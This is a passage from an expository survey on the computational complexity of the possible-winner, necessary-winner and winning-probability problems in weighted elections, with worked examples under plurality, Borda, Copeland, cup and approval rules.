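Since z1 + z2 + z3 = 2K, the left side equals 34K + z1 + z2, so z1 + z2 is at most K and z3 is at least K. (The printed version of this line has the coefficients in the wrong places, but the paper goes on to use the correct result.) For c not to overtake p, we need

33K + z2 + 2z3 ≤ 35K,

so z2 + 2z3 is at most 2K. Because z3 is at least K, this is possible only if z3 = K and z2 = 0, which leaves z1 = K. The open voters must therefore split evenly between the first segment and the last. Conversely, after an even split, b, p and c all have 35K points.

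For K = 3, the fixed voters have weights 33 and 21. Before the open voters are counted, a has 42 points, b has 96, p has 87 and c has 99, and p will finish with 105. If the open voters have weights {1, 2, 3}, the voter of weight 3 can stand at 2 and the other two at 3.2. Then b gains 6 + 3 = 9 points and c gains 6, so both also finish with 105. Suppose instead that the weights are {1, 1, 4}. If the voter of weight 4 stands to the right of 3, c gains at least 8 points and finishes with at least 107. If that voter stands to the left of 3, b gains 8 points from that ballot and at least 2 from the others, and finishes with at least 106.

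Faliszewski and colleagues also give weights for the case where p must be the sole winner. They replace 11K and 7K with 11K − 3 and 7K − 2, so an even split puts p one point ahead of b and c.

### Open questions about voters on a line

In 2025, Shachnai and colleagues left open whether possible winners are easy to find under Borda with unweighted voters and one-dimensional preferences when the number of candidates isn't fixed. Their scheduling algorithm doesn't apply because Borda gives points to every place except the last. They connect this problem to whether Borda is easy to manipulate when voters are unweighted and ballots are single-peaked, a question that had been open for over a decade. *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* (2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case of two manipulators, which is NP-hard when ballots don't have to be single-peaked.

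A hardness proof for possible winners doesn't seem to settle the manipulation question, although Shachnai and colleagues write that it would. A manipulator is a voter whose interval covers the whole line, while the proof could depend on voters with short intervals, as their Borda proof does. A fast algorithm for possible winners would be more useful for studying manipulation, since it would also work for manipulators in elections where all voters have positions on the line.

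For weighted voters, they ask which natural quantity, when small, makes the one-dimensional problem tractable. They also leave open the complexity of some k-approval rules with weighted voters and two or more issues.

### Ballots that rank only the favourites

In *Campaigns for Lazy Voters*, Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues (2012) call a ballot truncated if it ranks only the voter's top few candidates. The unranked candidates all come below the ranked ones, in an unknown order. A ballot can also be truncated at the other end, if a voter names only the candidates they like least.

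A blank ballot is a truncated ballot with no names on it, so finding possible winners with truncated ballots is at least as hard as manipulation and no harder than the general problem. For voters of equal weight, Baumeister and colleagues proved that the problem is easy under k-approval with any number of candidates, even if voters have ranked candidates at both the top and the bottom of their ballots. With arbitrary partial ballots, the k-approval problem is NP-complete for every fixed k of at least 2.

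When voters have weights, every hardness result for manipulation also applies here, so deciding whether p is a possible winner is NP-complete under Borda and veto with three candidates. As before, this is true even if every incomplete ballot ranks p first.

For other rules, truncation at the bottom of the ballot makes weighted elections easy:

- Under plurality, any name at the top of a ballot settles where its point goes, and p gets the points from all blank ballots. If voters instead name only their least favourite candidate, the problem is NP-complete with three candidates, because the plurality reduction needs only voters who have put p last.
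- Under single transferable vote and plurality with runoff, three candidates are easy as long as every voter has named a favourite. The first-round totals are then known, and every voter whose favourite has dropped out can support p in the final. The hardness proof for these rules depends on voters who may still choose their first place.
- Under the cup, the problem is easy for any number of candidates if each of them appears once in the agenda.

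Baumeister and colleagues listed the cup among their open cases in 2012, but the algorithm for manipulating it needs only a small change to handle truncated ballots. The algorithm builds a common ranking for the manipulators, and voters with truncated ballots can all use that ranking to order their unranked candidates. This works because their ballots leave the order of those candidates completely open and already settle every comparison that involves a ranked candidate. The ballots in the cup's hardness proof are not truncated, because they fix a over c but allow b to go anywhere.

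### Counting short ballots as they are

Some elections count a short ballot as the voter's final vote, with no missing places to fill in. Baumeister and colleagues mention Slovenia, where unranked candidates get no points under Borda, and the Irish Green Party, whose version of Borda gives every unranked candidate the points for the next free place.

These conventions can make manipulation harder. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, in *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties*, compared four of them for Borda with three candidates and single-peaked ballots. If every voter must rank all three candidates, weighted manipulation is easy. If voters may name only their favourite, the result depends on how the ballot is scored:

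| Convention | Points for the named candidate | Points for each of the others | Weighted manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tied place | 2 | 0 | easy |
| Highest tied place | 2 | 1 | NP-complete |
| Average of the tied places | 2 | ½ | NP-complete |
| Rounding down | 1 | 0 | NP-complete |

Under the first convention, the manipulators can name only p, and neither rival gains anything. For the second, suppose p again stands between a and b, and two other voters, each of weight 3K, have named only a and only b. For K = 3, these two ballots give p 18 points and each rival 27. Manipulators with a total weight of 6 can bring p to 30, so each rival can gain at most 3 points without overtaking p. Naming only p would give each rival 6. The manipulators must therefore rank everybody and divide second place evenly by weight, which is possible with weights {1, 2, 3} but not {1, 1, 4}.

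On a complete single-peaked ballot, p gets at least the average of its two rivals' scores. A ballot that names only candidate a gives two points to a and one to each of the others, so p falls below that average. Both rivals can then be ahead of p together, as they can under (3, 1, 0).

*Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* describes the same general effect: truncated voting brings back hardness that single-peaked preferences had removed.

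### Candidates who enter late

In the last kind of incomplete election, a late candidate enters after every voter has ranked all the original candidates. Each voter may place the late candidate anywhere in their ranking, so this isn't a special case of truncated ballots, where unranked candidates must stay below the ranked ones.

Baumeister, Roos and Rothe (2011), in *Computational Complexity of Two Variants of the Possible Winner Problem*, proved that one newcomer is enough to make weighted plurality NP-complete, even if there were only two candidates before. The original election between p and d consists of:

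- a ballot of weight K that ranks p over d,
- a ballot of weight ki that ranks d over p for each number ki.

Candidate d has 2K points and candidate p has K. Each voter's ranking of p against d is fixed, so p can never have more than K points. Candidate p can share first place only if the newcomer, a, takes some of d's first places, and a gains every point that d loses this way. Since d must lose at least K points and a must gain at most K, the ballots that put a first must have a total weight of exactly K.

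With {1, 2, 3}, p starts with 3 points and d with 6. If the voter of weight 3 ranks a first, all three candidates have 3 points. With {1, 1, 4}, the voter of weight 4 gives either d or a at least 4 points, so p loses. If six voters of weight 1 replaced these three, three of them could rank a first and p would tie for first place. To test whether p can win alone, we give p's supporter weight K + 1.

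Baumeister and colleagues prove the same for 2-approval with one newcomer, though their proof needs a growing number of original candidates. For each number ki, a voter of that weight ranks a different minor candidate first and a strong rival, b, second. Another voter, of weight K, supports p and one more minor candidate. Again b has 2K points and p has K. If the newcomer enters the top two on one of b's ballots, b drops to third place and the newcomer gains exactly the points b loses. Each minor candidate appears in the top two on only one ballot, so none of them stops p from winning. Adding more minor candidates at the top of every ballot extends the proof to k-approval for any larger fixed k.

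Borda and veto, by contrast, are easy with late candidates, for any weights and any number of candidates. Under Borda, the best place for a newcomer is directly below p on every ballot. This increases p's lead over everyone further down by one point and doesn't change the lead of anyone above p. The newcomer is behind p on every ballot, so it can't win. Suppose a voter of weight 4 ranks q over p and a voter of weight 3 ranks p over q. Candidate q wins by 4 to 3. If a newcomer enters directly below p on both ballots, p wins with 10 points, against 8 for q and 3 for the newcomer.

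Under veto, the same placement moves p out of last place wherever p was last. It is best for every scoring rule in which the difference in points between neighbouring places never shrinks towards the bottom of the ballot. Baumeister and colleagues list the problem as easy under these rules when voters have equal weight, and credit the result to Chevaleyre and colleagues. Weights make no difference, because the best place on one ballot doesn't depend on the others.

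Late candidates thus reverse the results for weighted manipulation, which is easy under plurality but NP-complete under Borda and veto.

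## Who must win, who is likely to win, and what happens when the weights are unknown

A candidate p is not a necessary winner if some rival finishes ahead of p in even one completion of the ballots. Under scoring rules, this makes necessary winners easy to recognise, even with many candidates and weights of any size.

### One rival at a time

Xia and Conitzer gave a polynomial-time algorithm for voters of equal weight, and different weights require only an extra multiplication step. For each rival w, the algorithm completes every ballot to make w's lead over p as large as possible, counting the lead as negative if p is ahead. It then multiplies each lead by the voter's weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, w beats p in this completion. If no rival has a positive sum, p is a necessary co-winner, and if every sum is negative, p is a necessary sole winner.

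There are two kinds of ballot to complete:

- If the voter has not ranked p above w, the algorithm puts w as high and p as low as the ballot allows. The candidates who must be above w go at the top, and those who must be below p go at the bottom. No candidate can belong to both groups, since p would then have to be above w.
- If the voter has ranked p above w, the algorithm tries every pair of places the two can take and chooses the smallest difference in points. Under Borda, this means leaving as few candidates between them as possible. Under (3, 1, 1, 0), it also matters where they stand: p gets two points more than w in first and second place, but no more than w in second and third.

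Suppose a Borda election has two complete ballots, abc with weight 1 and bac with weight 2, and a third voter of weight 2 who has fixed only a over b. The complete ballots give a 4 points, b 5 and c none. The third ballot must give a at least 2 points more than b, so b finishes at least 1 point behind a. It can give c at most 2 points more than a, so c finishes at least 2 points behind a. Therefore a must win. Comparing a's lowest possible total, 6, with b's highest, 7, would wrongly suggest that b could win. These totals cannot occur together, because a has 6 points only if the third voter chooses cab, and b has 7 only if the voter chooses abc, which gives a 8.

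A possible winner must keep all rivals from overtaking it in the same completion. In the plurality election where p has 3 points and voters of weights 1, 2 and 3 must choose a or b, the test for necessary winners gives all six points to a, which shows that p can lose. To find out whether p can win, we have to divide the six points between a and b.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed that, with blank ballots, trying one rival at a time also works for Copeland and maximin. Copeland is harder with partial ballots. If a voter has ranked p above w, the ballot can put w above a third candidate x, or x above p, but not both. Under a scoring rule, we can choose the better option on each ballot separately, but Copeland counts contests won, so the best choice on one ballot depends on the others. Xia and Conitzer proved that finding necessary winners under Copeland is coNP-complete when the number of candidates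 can grow, even with equal weights.

### The cup with three and four candidates

Suppose a meets b in the cup, the winner meets c, and the total weight is odd. Then a or b can win only by beating both other candidates, which makes it the Condorcet winner. We can check whether a must win by testing its two contests separately. Candidate c must win exactly when neither a nor b can become the Condorcet winner, which we can check with one completion of the ballots for each. Necessary winners are therefore easy to find with three candidates, whatever the weights.

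Lang and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete with four or more. They add a candidate d, who meets the winner of the first two contests in the final. The election consists of:

- a complete ballot of weight 1 that ranks cdba,
- a complete ballot of weight 2K − 1 that ranks cdab,
- a complete ballot of weight 2K − 1 that ranks dbca,
- a complete ballot of weight 2k1 that ranks dbac,
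- for each of the other numbers ki, a partial ballot of weight 2ki that fixes only a over c.

All the complete ballots rank d above a and b, and together they outweigh the partial ballots, so d beats a and b in every completion. This is why the first number has a complete ballot. If it were partial too, the partial ballots would outweigh the complete ones by 1.

So only c can stop d from winning. As in the three-candidate election, a always beats c, so c reaches the final only if b beats a and c beats b, which requires an even split. Completing the first number's ballot doesn't change this, because we can choose its group as the one that ranks b over a. If there is an even split, the partial voters can also rank d last, and c wins the final. So d is a necessary winner exactly when the numbers cannot be split evenly.

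With {1, 2, 3}, the partial ballots have weights 4 and 6. If the first voter completes the ballot as bacd and the second as acbd, b beats a by 1, c beats b by 1 and c beats d by 9. With {1, 1, 4}, d wins every time.

The theorem is stated for any agenda, but the proof covers only this one and larger agendas that extend it. If c met d in a semifinal instead, c could eliminate d and then lose the final, so d might not win even when the numbers do not split.

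### When to stop asking

An organiser who is still collecting preferences can stop once every completion has the same winner or winners. Under a scoring rule, this is easy to check after each answer, even though finding all the possible winners is NP-complete. The result is settled if some candidate is a necessary sole winner, and still open if no candidate is even a necessary co-winner.

In the remaining case, p always wins or ties for first place. A rival q can then share first place only by tying with p, and the rival test shows whether q can. The result is certain if every rival who can tie with p is also a necessary co-winner.

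Knowing the possible winners can also help the organiser choose what to ask voters next. Walsh suggests settling only the order of the possible winners, but this does not work under Borda. Suppose the open voter in the Borda example has weight 1 instead of 2. Then c cannot win, and every voter has already compared a with b. But a and b tie if the open voter chooses abc or cab, and a wins alone if they choose acb, so the organiser still has to ask about c.

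For the cup with four candidates, it can be hard to know when to stop asking voters. The majority-graph heuristic doesn't always help. In the cup election with {1, 1, 4}, it returns both c and d, so the organiser would keep asking although d has already won.

Deciding when to stop collecting preferences is easier if ballots are single-peaked on a known line and the rule elects the Condorcet winner. Walsh's method finds the weighted median of the voters' leftmost possible favourites, then that of their rightmost possible favourites. If both medians are the same candidate, that candidate must win.

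For example, suppose a, b, c and d stand on a line in that order. A voter of weight 3 favours b, one of weight 2 favours a or b, and another of weight 2 favours b, c or d. Both medians are b, so the organiser doesn't need to find out the last two voters' favourites.

### From weights to correlated votes

When the result is still open, the organiser may want to know how likely each candidate is to win. Conitzer and Sandholm studied whether p's probability of winning is greater than a given number r. Suppose some ballots are complete, and each of the others is equally likely to be any ranking, independently of the rest. Then p's probability of winning is greater than 0 exactly when p is a possible winner, so the question with r = 0 is as hard as weighted manipulation.

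They then replaced each voter of weight k with k voters of weight 1 who always cast identical ballots. This changes no candidate's chances, so the probability question is also hard for voters of equal weight. Walsh extended the argument from blank ballots to partial ones by showing that if finding possible winners is NP-complete with weights, evaluating probabilities is hard without them. Walsh calls the unweighted probability problem NP-complete, but proves only that it is NP-hard. When r is greater than 0, one winning completion is no longer enough to prove that the answer is "yes".

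This transfer works only if the copies of a heavy voter are perfectly correlated, because independent copies can support different candidates. For independent voters of equal weight and a fixed number of candidates, the probabilities are easy to compute.

Even perfect correlation between voters does not make the problem hard if the input lists every voter separately. With n voters on the list, no group of identical voters is larger than n, so each group acts as one voter with a small weight, and the algorithm for small weights applies. The problem becomes hard only if the input can describe a group by its size, because a thirty-digit number can then represent more voters than anyone could list. Conitzer and Sandholm note that such distributions can have a concise description, but a group described this way is equivalent to one weighted voter.

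Real votes usually fall between independence and perfect correlation. Suppose they all depend on one event with a few possible outcomes, such as a court ruling before election day, and are independent once the outcome is known. Then we can compute each candidate's probability of winning under each outcome and average the results, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

### Computing the chance of winning

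Hazon and colleagues assume that each voter has a list of possible ballots with known probabilities and that voters choose independently. Their algorithm is the dynamic program described earlier, except that it stores the probability of each combination of totals, not just whether it can occur.

In the plurality election with weights 1, 2 and 3, suppose each voter chooses a or b with equal probability. Two of the eight outcomes give each rival 3 points, so p shares first place with probability 1/4. With weights 1, 1 and 4, the probability is 0.

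Hazon and colleagues also give an example with three voters of equal weight:

| Voter | Possible ballots and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | abc 1/2, cab 1/3, bac 1/6 |
| 2 | bca 3/4, bac 1/4 |
| 3 | cab 9/10, bac 1/10 |

If a random draw breaks ties, the chances of a, b and c winning are 15, 40 and 45 percent under plurality, and 22.5, 36.25 and 41.25 percent under Borda. For Copeland, the paper gives 11.25, 58.75 and 30 percent, which seems to be a mistake. With probability 33.75 percent, the ballots are abc, bca and cab, which form a majority cycle. In the printed figures, this three-way tie counts as a win for b. Dividing its probability equally among the three candidates gives the same chances as under Borda.

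The candidate most likely to win does not always have the highest expected score. *Most Expected Winner* (2023) compares these two ways of choosing a winner and gives a plurality election in which they disagree. They also disagree here, since c is more likely to win under plurality but b has the higher expected score, about 1.27 votes to c's 1.23. Expected scores are easier to compute because we can average each ballot separately and add the results. Correlation between voters does not affect the total.

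Like the algorithm for possible winners, the algorithm for winning probabilities is fast only if the number of candidates is fixed and the weights are small. Hazon and colleagues illustrate a fixed number of candidates with a group choosing one of the 24 hours of the day for a meeting. With 100 voters, there are about 5 × 10²⁴ different possible plurality results, so the method is practical only for far fewer candidates.

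### Counting instead of deciding

When the number of candidates can grow, Hazon and colleagues proved that computing a candidate's probability of winning is #P-hard for plurality, Borda and Copeland, even if all voters have equal weight. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, where each solution is easy to check. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class.

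The plurality proof starts with k workers and k tasks, where each worker can do only some of the tasks. A perfect matching gives every worker a different task they can do. Checking whether one exists is easy, but counting them is #P-hard.

In the election, each worker is a voter and each task is a candidate. A worker votes with probability 1/k for each task they can do, and otherwise votes for a spare candidate. Of two additional voters, one always votes for p and the other for the spare candidate. Since p has one vote, p shares first place exactly when no candidate has two votes, which happens when the workers vote for k different tasks. Each perfect matching occurs with probability 1/kᵏ, so multiplying the probability that p shares first place by kᵏ gives the number of perfect matchings.

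For example, if two workers can each do both of two tasks, there are two matchings and p shares first place with probability 2/4. If the second worker can do only the first task, there is one matching and the probability is 1/4.

The proofs for Borda and Copeland use the fact that a ballot and its reverse cancel out. Half of the voters cast fixed ballots. If the other half cast the reverse of each fixed ballot once, all candidates tie, and p wins if ties go to p. Otherwise, another candidate finishes ahead of p. The ways of producing this tie again correspond to perfect matchings.

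The earlier network flow can still be used to check quickly whether p has any chance of winning under plurality when the weights are equal, but even this question is NP-complete when they differ.

In practice, an organiser can estimate a candidate's chance of winning by simulating random completions of the election, under any voting rule that is fast to apply. Ten thousand simulations give a standard error of at most half a percentage point. But simulation can't reliably distinguish a candidate who cannot win from one who wins in a single completion out of a quintillion.

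Under approval voting, possible winners are easy to find even with weights, but Walsh points out that the probability of winning is hard to evaluate. An election with two candidates, p and q, shows why. For each number ki, a voter of weight ki approves either only p or only q, with equal probability. By symmetry, p and q are equally likely to win outright, so p wins or ties with probability 1/2 plus half the probability of a tie.

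With weights {1, 2, 3}, two of the eight outcomes are ties, and p wins with probability 5/8. With {1, 1, 4}, the probability is 1/2. Deciding whether it is greater than 1/2 therefore solves PARTITION, although it is easy to see that p can win in both elections. These voters are independent, so the problem is hard here only because the weights can have many digits. With many candidates, the problem is also hard for approval voting without weights, since the voters in the matching election can each approve a single candidate.

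### Complete ballots and unknown weights

Baumeister, Roos and colleagues, in *The Possible Winner Problem with Uncertain Weights*, reversed the problem so that all the ballots are complete but some of the weights are unknown. They ask whether these weights can be chosen so that p wins. At a shareholder meeting, for instance, everybody may know which strategy each shareholder prefers but not how many shares each will hold on the day. In a ranking of universities, the criteria act as voters, and the organiser decides how much each one counts.

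In the basic version, each unknown weight can be any non-negative number. Other versions cap the sum of these weights, restrict each weight to a given range, or do both. Each of these four versions can use whole or fractional weights, which makes eight variants. In all the results below, p may share first place and the number of candidates is not fixed.

Fractional weights are easy for every scoring rule. Suppose ballot i has unknown weight xi and gives pi points to p and wi points to a rival w, and that w leads by L points on the ballots with known weights. Then p at least catches up with w if

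x1(p1 − w1) + ... + xn(pn − wn) ≥ L.

The points are known because the ballots are complete, so this is a linear inequality in the weights. There is one such inequality for each rival, and caps and ranges only add more. A linear program can find fractional weights that satisfy them all in polynomial time.

The method extends to Bucklin's rule if we test each possible winning level in turn, and to plurality with runoff if we test each possible opponent of p in the final. It does not extend to Copeland, because a small change in the weights can reverse a contest and move a whole point from one candidate to another. In 2012, Baumeister and colleagues left the case of fractional weights open for Copeland and ranked pairs. With three candidates, though, Copeland is easy because there are only 27 combinations of wins, losses and ties, and we can check each one with a linear program.

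### When whole weights are harder

Here is an election in which p can win with fractional weights but not with whole ones. Under 4-approval, four ballots of unknown weight approve p and three of the rivals 1 to 6:

- p, 1, 2, 3
- p, 1, 4, 5
- p, 2, 4, 6
- p, 3, 5, 6

Each rival already has one point from other ballots, p has none, and the unknown weights of the four remaining ballots may add up to at most 2. Rival 1 gains as much as p from the first two ballots and nothing from the last two, so the last two must have a combined weight of at least 1 for p to catch up. The same condition applies to every other pair of ballots because of the other five rivals. If every ballot has weight 1/2, all the conditions hold, and p and all six rivals have 2 points. Whole weights cannot meet the conditions within the limit. At most one ballot can have weight 0, because any two must add up to at least 1,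 so the total is at least 3.

Without the cap, the problem with whole-number weights is easy for k-approval. We give every ballot that approves p a large weight, or the largest in its range, and every other ballot the smallest. No rival can gain more than p from a ballot that approves p, so making that ballot heavier never hurts p.

With a cap, we have to choose which of these ballots to support, and the difficulty depends on how many rivals each one helps. Under plurality, a vote for p helps no rivals. Under 2-approval, it helps one, and we can use network flow to keep every rival within its limit. Under 4-approval, it helps three, which is enough to encode exact cover by 3-sets. Baumeister and colleagues proved that k-approval with a cap is NP-complete for every fixed k of at least 4, but left 3-approval open.

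Neveling, Rothe and Weishaupt returned to the problem in *The Possible Winner Problem with Uncertain Weights Revisited* (2021), and the combined journal version is *The possible winner with uncertain weights problem* (Baumeister, Neveling and colleagues, 2023). The manuscript of that version, included in Weishaupt's doctoral thesis, *Deciding the Uncertain* (2022), shows that the problem is easy for 3-approval. Every ballot that approves p also approves two rivals, so we can draw it as a line between them. The ballot's weight is the number of times we use the line, and there is a limit on the total uses of the lines that meet at each rival. This is a generalised matching problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

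Weishaupt also reports that plurality with runoff and veto with runoff are easy in all the whole-number variants. For plurality with runoff without caps or ranges, if a ballot of unknown weight ranks p first, we can make it heavy enough for p to win. If there is no such ballot, p's first-round total is fixed, and any rival who has to finish behind p can have only a limited number of votes, which limits the weights we need to consider.

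For Copeland, the problem is hard with whole-number weights even without a stated cap, because the election itself imposes one. Baumeister and colleagues start from an exact cover problem with 3q elements, each represented by a candidate. On the ballots with known weights, p beats a strong rival d by q + 1, and each element candidate beats p by q − 3. To share first place, p must still beat d and overtake every element candidate.

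There is one ballot of unknown weight for each subset. It ranks d above p, so each unit of weight reduces p's lead over d by 1, and the total weight can be at most q. It also ranks the subset's three elements above p and the other elements below p. With a total weight of at most q, p can beat every element candidate only if q of these ballots have weight 1 and no two of their subsets overlap, which means those subsets form an exact cover.

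| Rule | Fractional weights | Whole weights, no cap | Whole weights with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto, 2-approval, 3-approval | easy | easy | easy |
| k-approval, for a fixed k of at least 4 | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | easy | easy |
| Bucklin | easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | open in 2012 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

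The hard cases in this table are hard only when the number of candidates can grow. If that number is fixed, we can combine identical ballots, which leaves at most one unknown weight for each ranking, or six weights for three candidates. Lenstra's algorithm can then find whole-number weights quickly for every rule in the table, after dividing the problem into a fixed number of cases where necessary. So with three candidates, choosing weights for known ballots is easy, but completing ballots with known weights is NP-complete.

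Baumeister and colleagues suggested studying elections in which both the preferences and the weights are uncertain. If each voter can have a separate range of possible weights, this combined problem is NP-hard with three candidates wherever the original weighted problem is, because a range can be a single number.
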